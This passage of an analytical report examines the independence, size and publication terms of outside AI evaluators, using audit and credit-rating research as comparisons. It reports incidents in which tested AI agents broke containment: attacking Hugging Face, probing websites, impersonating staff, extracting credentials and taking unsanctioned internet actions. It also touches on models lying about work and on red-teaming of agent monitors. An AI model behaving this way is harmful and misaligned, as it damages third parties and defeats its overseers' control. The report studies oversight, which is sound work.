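Consulting doesn't explain everything, since a $25 million audit fee gives an auditor good reason to keep a client happy even if it sells the client nothing else. A single scandal also can't show how often consulting leads to bad audits, because nobody investigates the cases in which an auditor sold advice and did its job properly.

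### Does consulting make auditors less strict?

From 2001, US companies had to disclose what they paid their auditors, which let researchers study the ordinary cases. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) used those disclosures to look for signs that companies had adjusted their profits. Companies that paid more for non-audit services made larger discretionary accruals, which are the parts of reported profit that depend on managers' estimates. They were also more likely to beat forecasts by a small margin. Companies that paid higher audit fees showed fewer of these signs.

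DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam reached a different conclusion the same year in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* Among companies in financial trouble, they found no significant link between how much consulting an auditor sold a company and whether it gave a going-concern warning. They suggested that auditors' fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed the fees.

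Both results could be right. A going-concern warning is a clear yes-or-no decision, and if a company fails without one, its investors know whom to sue. An auditor who accepts a slightly generous estimate takes a much smaller risk. Similarly, an AI evaluator with a commercial interest might still report a model that plainly helped novices make a pathogen, but choose softer words when the evidence was uncertain. Evidence on dangerous capabilities is so often uncertain that reliable reporting of the clear cases wouldn't be very reassuring.

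But the link between consulting and adjusted profits is uncertain. *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew, 2003) re-examined it and found no systematic evidence of harm after taking companies' financial performance into account. The link may arise because fast-growing or struggling companies both buy more advice and have accounts that are harder to estimate.

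*Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) measured failure more directly, by whether companies later had to restate (correct) their accounts. The fee data came from the audit firms and covered years before disclosure was compulsory. Companies that bought more tax services from their auditor had fewer restatements, while those that bought more unspecified services had more. Fees for designing financial systems and for internal audit had no consistent link with restatements.

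Congress had already banned those last two services. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in July 2002 after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, forbids auditors of public companies to sell their audit clients nine types of service, including bookkeeping, valuations, management work and legal services. An auditor can still do tax work for a client if the client's audit committee approves it beforehand. The law didn't break up audit firms, and they can still sell consulting to companies they don't audit.

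Later research doesn't clearly show whether the ban improved audit quality. Causholli, Chambers and Payne (2014), in *Future Nonaudit Service Fees and Audit Quality*, found that before the law, audit quality appeared lower for clients who later bought more non-audit services, as if auditors had gone easy on them to win the work. The pattern disappeared after 2002. But auditors in those years also faced a new regulator and heavier penalties, and they remembered Andersen's collapse. Any of these could have made them more careful.

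*Did the PCAOB's Restrictions on Auditors' Tax Services Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, 2016) examines a narrower change. The audit regulator restricted some kinds of tax work in 2005, and auditors sold less of it, but Lennox found no improvement in audit quality. This fits the earlier finding that tax work was not a problem, and suggests that banning a service achieves little if that service was not harming audit quality.

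The research as a whole gives only moderate support for the idea that other business corrupts auditors. That shouldn't reassure us about AI evaluators, because auditors face lawsuits and inspections, and investors can see how much they earn from each kind of work. Developers don't have to publish what they pay an evaluator's owner or what the two sell together, so nobody could repeat the study by Frankel and colleagues on AI evaluations. If fear of punishment kept auditors honest despite their consulting fees, that safeguard is currently much weaker for AI evaluators.

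### The case for doing both

Advisers can know things that outside testers don't. Anthropic says that Accenture understands how businesses use AI in practice and will bring this perspective to its evaluations. Someone who has installed Claude at a bank will have seen which permissions customers give it, which warnings they ignore and how they switch off safeguards that get in their way. A tester who has only sent the model queries might never think of these things. Kinney and colleagues' result on tax services may likewise reflect tax specialists noticing errors that the auditors would have missed.

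This knowledge should help evaluators test whether software agents leak data or go beyond their instructions. But Accenture's business experience adds little to the biology evaluations that are hardest to staff, because installing Claude at banks doesn't teach people how to judge a plan for a biological weapon.

Accenture is also a customer, so it has reasons to want the truth. If Claude damaged a client's systems, Accenture could lose the client and face a lawsuit, so it needs to know about faults before it installs the model. This gives it an incentive to look hard for problems, but a weaker one to publish them, because it could protect its own clients by telling Anthropic privately. Also, hardly any victims of a biological attack would be able to hold Accenture responsible for it.

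An evaluator doesn't need a consulting contract to help fix the weaknesses it finds. Another argument for using advisers is that a team that knows the system can repair weaknesses within days, while a report that merely lists them may sit unread. But OpenAI has had help with repairs from two institutes that don't sell its models or earn a fee for the work. In 2025, OpenAI reported that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two new security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent product, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. The UK AI Security Institute gave OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards, and tested the safeguards repeatedly as OpenAI changed them.

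An evaluator that works closely with a developer on a safeguard becomes partly responsible for the result. After months of suggesting improvements, even a government tester may find it hard to say that the safeguard isn't good enough. A developer can reduce this problem by having one team help with the repairs and another do the final test, provided that two teams have the necessary skills.

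## Do fewer and larger firms do better or worse work?

An evaluator's size can affect its work even if it has no other business with the developer. A firm of 1,000 people that sells only evaluations can spread costs that ten competing firms of 100 people would each have to pay in full. But it also faces fewer competitors than they would, which changes how developers and regulators can treat it.

### What a large firm can afford

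A secure facility for handling unreleased models costs about the same whether a firm tests one model a year or twenty, and so does a legal team that can negotiate access and check that a hacking test is lawful. A large firm can also ask people who had no part in a test to review it before the report goes out. In a firm of ten, everyone who understands the test may have helped build it.

Having more staff helps when several developers want results in the same week. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of testing, in which two or more models attempt cyberattacks in at least thousands of simulations. A small team that received two such requests at once would have to turn one down or rush both.

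Some investigations are also expensive. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined what had gone wrong. METR (2026) estimated that the work used about $400,000 of API credits, which pay for running the models. METR accepted the credits for free. A large evaluator could have paid for them itself, which would have given it less reason to feel grateful to a developer.

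Insurance matters because a test can damage somebody else's systems. A small firm can't pay out more than it owns, so a $50 million lawsuit may worry it no more than a $5 million one. A large firm has more to lose and can more easily buy insurance, so the victim is more likely to receive compensation. The insurer may also insist on better precautions, although a well-insured firm has less reason of its own to be careful.

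### Can small evaluators contain the models they test?

In October 2026, AI agents probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff during an alignment evaluation involving Trajectory Labs, a public benefit corporation. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three separate events and reports that the agents accessed no private data.

Keeping agents inside a test takes network engineers, constant monitoring and somebody who can shut the test down at night. A small evaluator may not have all of these. But we can't conclude from one incident that a larger firm would have prevented it, and larger organisations have had worse incidents.

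Irregular, with about 125 staff, is one of the biggest specialists. It built a test in which a model helped a malicious employee steal data from a made-up company. The engineers unknowingly chose a company name that matched a real web address, and they had left internet access on. In a handful of runs, models exploited weaknesses in the real site, extracted passwords or similar credentials, and got into a live database. The mistake affected several of Irregular's customers.

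Irregular found such incidents in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, a small evaluator that runs 5,000 simulations would have a 39% chance of at least one incident, and a large one that runs 25,000 would have a 92% chance. A large firm should therefore expect more incidents in total, unless it is more careful.

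These incidents are hard to catch. If an evaluator reads a random 1% of its transcripts, it will miss any single incident 99% of the time. Automatic monitoring is also difficult, because in a hacking test even the permitted behaviour looks like an attack. Irregular is setting up a dedicated internal team to challenge its assumptions about security and containment, which is much easier for a firm of 125 people than for a firm of ten.

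Governments and developers have had the same problem. From 25 to 28 July 2026, agents that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing tried to attack real people and organisations. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's count of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. The attacks failed, and AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it had deliberately given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. The rate is far higher than Irregular's, but the tests differed too much to compare fairly. After the Hugging Face attack, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that even the AI labs could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their testing environments.

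A larger evaluator can afford better containment, but there is no good evidence yet that larger evaluators contain models better. Such evidence would require a count of incidents per test across many evaluators, which nobody seems to have published.

### Do large audit firms do better audits?

DeAngelo predicted that large auditors would be more honest because they have more to lose. Large firms can also hire and train better staff. Audits by the biggest firms tend to look better, but those firms also have bigger clients, whose accounts might look better whoever audited them.

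Lawrence, Minutti-Meza and Zhang (2011), in *Can Big 4 versus non-Big 4 differences in audit quality proxies ...*, tried to separate the effect of the auditor from the effect of its clients. They matched clients of the four largest firms with similar clients of smaller ones, partly by estimating how likely each company was to hire a large auditor. They then compared the companies' discretionary accruals, the return investors demanded for holding their shares, and the accuracy of analysts' forecasts. After matching, none of the three differed significantly between large and small auditors. Most of the large auditors' apparent advantage seemed to come from their clients' characteristics, especially size, though the researchers cautioned that they had not settled the question.

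DeFond, Erkens and Zhang replied in *Do Client Characteristics Really Drive the Big N Audit Quality Effect?* (2017) that the result may have depended on how the earlier team matched companies. Matching involves many choices, such as how similar two companies must be to count as a pair. They tried random combinations of these choices, kept the ones that produced well-balanced groups, and used four measures of quality. Most combinations favoured the large auditors on most of the measures. The two teams continued the argument in a published *Comment and Response*. Large auditors probably have some advantage, but it is unlikely to be huge if the result depends this much on the matching.

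Comparing AI evaluators by size would be difficult for the same reason. A large evaluator may attract developers that are more cooperative or have better safeguards, and its reports would then differ for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work.

Mergers offer a better test, because the client stays the same while its auditor becomes part of a larger firm. In *Big N Auditors and Audit Quality*, Jiang, Wang and Wang (2019) followed 331 companies whose small auditor was bought by one of the largest firms, and found that these companies' audits improved compared with those of other companies. Mergers between smaller firms made little difference. The study is probably the closest that auditing research comes to Deloitte's purchase of Gryphon, and it is evidence that a large buyer improves the work.

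The improvement seemed to come more from the large firms' general competence than from knowledge of the client's industry. A consultancy might similarly improve an AI evaluator's record-keeping, security and internal review, but it can't pass on knowledge of virology that it doesn't have. In auditing, the buyers were also experts in the work of the firms they bought, unlike most companies that have bought AI evaluators.

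A merger can spread specialist knowledge from one firm to the other. *Industry-Specific Knowledge Transfer in Audit Firms* (He, Kothari and colleagues, 2021) examined mergers of Chinese audit firms in which one firm knew an industry better than the other. After the merger, the less expert firm's existing clients had fewer errors in their accounts, and the gain was larger where the two groups of auditors were likely to communicate more. He, Kothari and colleagues caution that this may not hold outside China. But their results suggest that a merger between SecureBio and a weaker biology team could improve the weaker team's work, while a software company's purchase of SecureBio probably wouldn't bring a similar gain.

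Some audit firm mergers mainly save time. In *On the benefits of audit market consolidation*, Gong, Li and colleagues used rarely available data on the hours that Chinese auditors worked, and found that merged firms spent fewer hours on each audit without any loss of quality. In *The Effects of Non-Big 4 Mergers on Audit Efficiency and Audit Market Competition*, Kitto (2019) found similar savings when small and midsize US firms in the same market merged. Larger clients also began to move to the merged firms, so a merger can increase competition if it creates a new rival to the biggest firms.

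Christensen, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *The Audit Quality Effects of Small Audit Firm Mergers*, found that US regulators identified more deficiencies after small audit firms merged between 2004 and 2016. The evidence from discretionary accruals was weak, and there was no clear effect on the chance of a misstatement. So merging two small evaluators won't necessarily improve their work.

### Which clients does a merger add?

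Most of these studies can't show whether a merger made auditors more competent or more candid. Chan and Wu tried to isolate candour by looking at audits just after Chinese audit firms merged, before the auditors had time to become much more skilled. In their model, a merged firm has more to lose by giving in to a client, because clients of both original firms could leave if someone found out.

China had 68 mergers involving firms licensed to audit listed companies between 1999 and 2006, and the number of licensed firms fell from 106 to 72. Some mergers were between two licensed firms, while others joined a licensed firm with unlicensed ones, which had no listed clients. Both kinds made the firm larger, but auditors became stricter only after mergers between licensed firms. Listed clients gave an auditor more to lose, because their audits got more public scrutiny and a firm could lose its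 licence over them.

A merger between two AI evaluators would resemble one between two licensed firms, since clients of both would care about a dishonest evaluation. When a consultancy buys an evaluator, most of the clients the consultancy brings are more like the unlisted companies, with little reason to leave over a softened evaluation. Selling a specialist to a larger specialist should therefore be better for candour than selling it to an equally large consultancy.

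### When more competitors mean laxer work

If large firms behave well because they have profitable business to protect, competition could make them behave worse by reducing those profits. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) tested this in the market for company bonds, where the company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating. Moody's and Standard & Poor's had long dominated this market, but the share of ratings issued by another agency, Fitch, grew from less than a tenth in a typical industry in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Fitch's share grew faster in some industries than in others, so the researchers could compare them.

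Where Fitch gained more market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings were less closely related to bond prices. Standard & Poor's ratings also became worse at predicting which companies would fail to pay their debts. In one analysis, companies with poor ratings were 7.7 times as likely as companies with good ratings to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when its share was high.

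In the industries where Fitch grew, companies' accounts predicted defaults as well as before, so the problem was probably worse ratings rather than defaults that were harder to predict. Fitch's share also wasn't related to how much companies were borrowing or to several measures of their profits. The study can't entirely rule out some other difference between the industries, but it makes a good case that competition was responsible.

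*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found similar results on a much larger scale in New York vehicle inspections. It examined 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 licensed facilities from 2007 to 2010. Because the state fixed the price, garages couldn't compete by charging less, but they could by passing cars that should have failed. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

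Each extra competitor within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so this means that about one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead. The effect shrank with each additional competitor but continued up to the sixth. New garages were more lenient than established ones, perhaps because they had few customers and a high risk of going out of business.

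Several details suggest that competition for customers caused the leniency. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of police departments and universities, did not become more lenient when there were more test facilities nearby. Competition also had little effect on luxury cars, whose owners rarely switched garages. It had more effect on cars from 2000 or earlier, which were easier to pass dishonestly because the rules were less strict about signs that a mechanic had erased the car's fault codes just before the test. If AI evaluators behave similarly, competition would do the most damage where the evidence is ambiguous and a mild conclusion is easy to defend.

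The garages also wanted customers to come back for repairs, which could be worth over $2,200 a year for a single car, while the test cost $11 or $27. The New York result therefore reflects both competition and the garages' interest in selling repairs. An evaluator that sold only evaluations might respond less to its competitors.

Competition can raise standards as well as lower them. Becker and Milbourn cite research showing that it improves the work of stock analysts. Investors who use the analysts' advice pay for it indirectly and soon learn whether a short-term forecast was right. Becker and Milbourn also cite a study of insurers' ratings, which became more informative when a second agency entered a market that had only one. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* suggests that competition weakens the temptation to inflate ratings of government debt.

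AI evaluation has more in common with corporate bond ratings and car inspections, since developers choose their evaluators and it may take years to learn whether an evaluation was right. AI evaluation is worse in one way, because developers can avoid an unfavourable report more easily than bond issuers can. Moody's and Standard & Poor's rate nearly all publicly issued US corporate bonds, even if the company refuses to pay, but an AI evaluator can't report on an unreleased model unless the developer invites it to.

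Limiting the number of evaluators, even to one, would protect candour only if developers had to use them. Drivers in New York must have their cars tested, but a developer that disliked the only suitable evaluator could do all its testing in-house unless a law or a major customer required an outside evaluator. If someone other than the developer assigned the evaluators, as in the Gujarat experiment, adding more of them would be much less risky, because a lenient evaluator couldn't attract extra clients.

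### Too few firms to punish

A firm with no competitors also has less to lose from a scandal. In the earlier example, the large firm's expected loss from concealment was $100 million, assuming its clients could go elsewhere. If only a twentieth of the business could move to another firm, the expected loss would fall to $5 million, less than the $10 million it would lose by reporting the danger. Becker and Milbourn conclude that concern for reputation works best when competition is modest. The firm then earns enough profit to be worth protecting, and its clients can still move to another firm.

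Regulators face a similar problem. In August 2005 the accounting firm KPMG admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters that helped rich clients evade at least $2.5 billion in US taxes. KPMG agreed to pay $456 million and accept an outside monitor, and prosecutors agreed to drop the criminal charge if it kept to the deal. Prosecutors also charged several former KPMG executives.

A conviction could have destroyed KPMG. Arthur Andersen had collapsed three years earlier after prosecutors indicted it, which left only four firms big enough to audit most of the largest companies. Alberto Gonzales, the attorney general, said that convicting an organisation can harm innocent workers and even the national economy. Prosecutors might have spared KPMG anyway because it cooperated, but with only four large firms left, a conviction would have done much more harm to everybody else.

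China's regulators had more freedom. Chan and Wu describe how the regulators took away two audit firms' licences in 1998 for failed audits, and the firms permanently lost all their listed clients. There were still 106 licensed firms at the end of 1999, so companies had plenty of other auditors to choose from.

Specialists in biological weapons are so scarce that a government could easily find itself in the American position. If it suspended the only team able to grade a biology trial, it would have to delay new models or let developers release them without that check. It could still fine the firm or ban the individuals responsible, but a firm that knows the government can't do without it has less reason to be careful.

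### Running out of unconflicted evaluators

The other danger of having few firms is that all of them may have business ties to the same developer. If each firm independently has a 70% chance of such a tie, the chance that all of them have one is about 24% with four firms (0.7⁴) and about 3% with ten (0.7¹⁰).

Assuming that these ties are independent is optimistic, because a successful developer is likely to sign partnerships with many large firms at once. Half the developers might instead be popular, with each evaluator having a 95% chance of a tie to a popular developer and a 45% chance of a tie to any other. The average chance would still be 70%, but a shortage of evaluators without conflicts would be much more likely. All of these figures are invented.

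| Number of evaluators | All conflicted, if ties are independent | All conflicted, if some developers are more popular |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 55% |
| 4 | 24% | 43% |
| 10 | 3% | 30% |

In the last column, going from four evaluators to ten helps much less. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the popular developers, which probably also have the most capable models.

A developer that wants a second opinion needs two unconflicted evaluators. If the firms' ties are independent of one another, it would have fewer than two 65% of the time with four firms and 15% of the time with ten. These figures assume that every evaluator can do every kind of test. If only two of the ten can test for biological dangers, the top row of the table applies to those tests.

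Mergers make the problem worse because the new firm inherits the ties of both old ones and because fewer firms remain. If two evaluators each have an independent 70% chance of a tie to a developer, the merged firm has a 91% chance of at least one. If four such firms merge into two, the chance that every evaluator has a conflict rises from 24% to 83%. These figures assume that the firms keep all their existing clients. A merged firm could end a consulting contract to evaluate the developer, but it would lose the income.

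US law stops large accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit. *Client consulting opportunities and the reemergence of Big 4 consulting practices* describes how these firms and their clients now often have to choose between an audit and a consulting relationship. A former partner at one of the four largest firms told the researchers that some clients would rather keep the firm as a consultant than as an auditor.

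If AI evaluators had to follow a similar rule, a developer could use it to get rid of a strict evaluator by offering the evaluator's owner a consulting contract worth far more than the evaluation. The owner would have to withdraw from the evaluation to accept the contract. With fewer evaluators in the market, a developer would need to offer fewer such contracts before only lenient evaluators remained.

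## How candid are published third-party evaluations so far?

A developer can also influence a finished evaluation by controlling what the evaluator may publish. Outsiders then struggle to tell whether a report is mild because the evaluator was timid or because the developer cut the worrying parts.

### Who decides what the public reads?

The strictest control is a confidentiality agreement like those METR signed for its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude. Under such an agreement, an evaluator can be completely frank with the developer without the public learning anything.

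A developer can also publish its own summary of the evaluator's work, usually in the system card. OpenAI says in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it reports outside findings there "where possible and relevant". OpenAI decides what is relevant. Even an accurate summary can omit the caveat the evaluator considered most important.

Evaluators that write their own reports usually have to let the developer remove confidential material. These removals can be fairly harmless. Lucas Sato of METR said that METR's public report on GPT-5 left out details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report, and that none of these omissions affected METR's conclusions.

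Delay is easier to justify than redaction, because a report that describes a way around a biological safeguard could help an attacker until the developer fixes the safeguard. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. But if the developer releases the model during the delay, the report comes too late to influence the decision to release it.

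Some reports are never published, and nobody outside the companies knows how many, so any estimate of candour based on published reports is uncertain.

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources, reported that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish in private negotiations. They worried that people working inside one company could take its secrets to a rival. One proposal was for company employees to watch the evaluators as they worked.

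The companies' worry is reasonable, but readers often need the information that companies most want to protect. How fast a company's research is speeding up, for example, is both a trade secret and evidence about risk. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two days after that story, Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six METR staff would have access like an employee's and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions.

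Anthropic gives evaluators other than METR less access and more limited rights to publish. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators. Besides METR, Anthropic named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. So Accenture, which earns money from installing Claude, seems to have weaker publication rights than METR, which takes no money from Anthropic. A mild report from Accenture could mean that the model is safe, but it could also reflect Accenture's income from Claude or the limits on what it can publish.

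OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The details of the agreements vary a good deal, but all four organisations can publish, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

| Evaluator | Developer | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six staff, with access like an employee's | Narrow redactions, no veto |
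| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | Redactions; OpenAI must confirm what its employees say, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and their unedited reasoning | Redactions; no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| METR | OpenAI | Models and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Redactions and requests for delay |
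| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

Under Apollo's rule about employees, if an engineer says that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof, such as a log. The rule keeps gossip and misunderstandings out of the report, but it also lets OpenAI block a true statement by declining to confirm it. According to Apollo's summary of the terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can then tell readers that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. Under the same terms, OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

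Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe the limits of its own work "meta-transparency". The right is useful when a report has one or two gaps, but less so when most of the evidence is missing, because readers then learn only that they can't check the conclusion.

Transluce faces the harshest restriction. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may publish results only about released models. If Transluce found that the unreleased model was deceiving OpenAI's staff, it could not publish that finding. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody other than the company's managers will see them, but that committee can't replace a government agency or a sceptical outside researcher.

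Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any request for more access. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If every evaluator did this, readers could compare how open different developers were.

Many AI safety researchers think that OpenAI's programme falls far short of the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's, but describes the pilot as a first step towards a fuller assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI broke the pledge, but welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the four organisations are good choices.

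### What METR published about Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the best evidence so far of what an evaluator can say under such terms. In autumn 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team saw internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous pace.

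Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely, but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

The missing evidence matters because the estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, as Lorica points out. An outside researcher who thinks 1.4 is a better estimate than 2 can't examine the redacted evidence before disputing METR's conclusion.

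METR used its access to disagree with Anthropic in public. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research a great deal, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version of the report, which was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so the public wording wasn't false. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

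In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this.

METR had criticized Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claims about the risk of models automating research. Anthropic planned to revise the report. METR could have spared Anthropic embarrassment by publishing only its updated review, but it also published the original, with an appendix on how the two differed.

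METR has also defended Anthropic's secrecy when it thought that was justified. Anthropic cut five passages from its public report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026), which had seen the full text, reviewed each cut. It judged that publishing the passages would have done Anthropic some harm without helping the public much to understand the risk. It also corrected two of Anthropic's labels, saying that one passage marked as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive.

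When several developers take part in one report, the evaluator has to satisfy all of them. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each of four developers, and each developer then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. The developers could also withdraw, and METR did not flag every removal, so readers can't tell exactly how much is missing. But METR might not have persuaded four competitors to share their internal models on stricter terms.

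Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic for its work to count as oversight. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people they audited would normally have to withdraw.

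METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which is good evidence that METR isn't simply protecting a friend. But friendship could still affect which questions METR asks, or how serious an issue has to be before METR calls it a problem, and readers couldn't tell from its reports.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that even evaluators without such ties have to rely on judgement, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Other researchers can't improve or correct that judgement unless they see the evidence. On this view, showing evidence privately to a trusted evaluator is a poor substitute for publishing more of it.

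### What most reports leave out

METR's reports on Anthropic are unusually detailed, so they may give too favourable an impression of the field. A wider review, *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), examined 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems from October 2023 to February 2025. It scored each report from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive information) on nine things a reader would need to know. The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the testing, so a report could get full marks for review by admitting that it had had no independent review and explaining why.

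The average score was 0.86. Reports scored highest on describing their limitations (1.30) and what was evaluated (1.25). They scored lowest on integrity (0.15), which covers how the developer chose the evaluators and who paid them, and on the evaluators' access and resources (0.35). Twelve of the 20 reports gave some information about the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background.

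Developers wrote 13 of the 20 reports, and METR, Apollo and government institutes wrote the other seven. The published scores average about 1.0 for the outside reports and 0.8 for the developers' reports. The outside reports were clearly better at describing limitations (1.7 against 1.1), but all seven scored zero on integrity. Only three reports scored above zero on integrity, and all were by developers, two from Google and one from Cohere.

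These zeros don't mean that the outsiders were hiding payments. METR, for example, describes its funding on its website. But someone who reads only the report would know nothing about the evaluator's incentives, which is a serious gap if the evaluator belongs to a consultancy that also sells the developer's products.

The comparison is rough because it covers only seven outside reports, and the survey is nearly two years old. METR's later reports describe access and redactions far more fully. The survey also treats all kinds of evaluation alike, although a report on a biology test needs details that a report on a deception test doesn't, such as who marked the answers. The STREAM standard would be a better way to assess reports on biology tests.

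### Do developers act on what evaluators report?

Candid findings protect the public only if somebody responds to them. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026. It identified 1,120 separate findings and classed 211 of them as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could pose a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks.

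Of these findings, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some way, but only one case led to binding action.

The 86% probably overstates how often developers ignored a finding. The study counted a response only if the company publicly described a specific fix, such as a new safeguard, and attributed it to the finding. A company that quietly fixed the problem would be counted the same as one that did nothing. Companies have some reason not to publicize a fix, since doing so also reveals the flaw.

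About one finding in five was adverse by the study's definition, so outsiders do publish bad news. But academics can often test a released model without asking the developer, so they have no contract to lose. The 449 reports therefore don't show how candid an evaluator is when it depends on a developer for access to an unreleased model.

Stephen Casper worked on this study and *Audit Cards*, and both call for more formal accountability. Their counts may still be right, but it would be useful for a team with different views to repeat them.

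### What deeper access changes

A candid report can still mislead if the evaluator couldn't test the model thoroughly. METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, and said it expected higher benchmark scores with more effort, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. A reader who took METR's scores as the limit of o3's abilities would have underestimated the model.

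Even with more time to test the finished model, evaluators would have missed some dangers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) points out that most outside evaluators have tested models by sending them queries remotely, which reveals little about whether the developer could catch its own AI agents misbehaving. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors its agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about. According to METR, one of its employees and a Redwood Research employee later spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and also found new vulnerabilities.

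Evaluators can work on site and still lack the access they need, however. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, METR and Redwood researchers worked at OpenAI for six days. According to Charnock and colleagues, the researchers could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The researchers could easily have missed something important, however willing they were to report it.

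Deeper access should also reduce false alarms. Suppose a model tells a user it ran a test when it didn't. An evaluator can't tell from the answer alone whether the model lied or got confused. An evaluator who can read the model's unedited reasoning may find that it mistook an old result for a new one. Training records could show whether the developer had accidentally rewarded such claims. Each piece of evidence rules out some explanations, so the evaluator has less need to choose between raising an alarm and ignoring the problem.

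But the more access an evaluator has inside a company, the more of its evidence is likely to be confidential. Anyone can rerun a test on a released model and dispute the result, whereas METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace rests mostly on evidence that outsiders may never see. Embedded assessment can therefore make an evaluator more competent while making the public more dependent on the evaluator's candour.

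### Does it matter who owns the evaluator?

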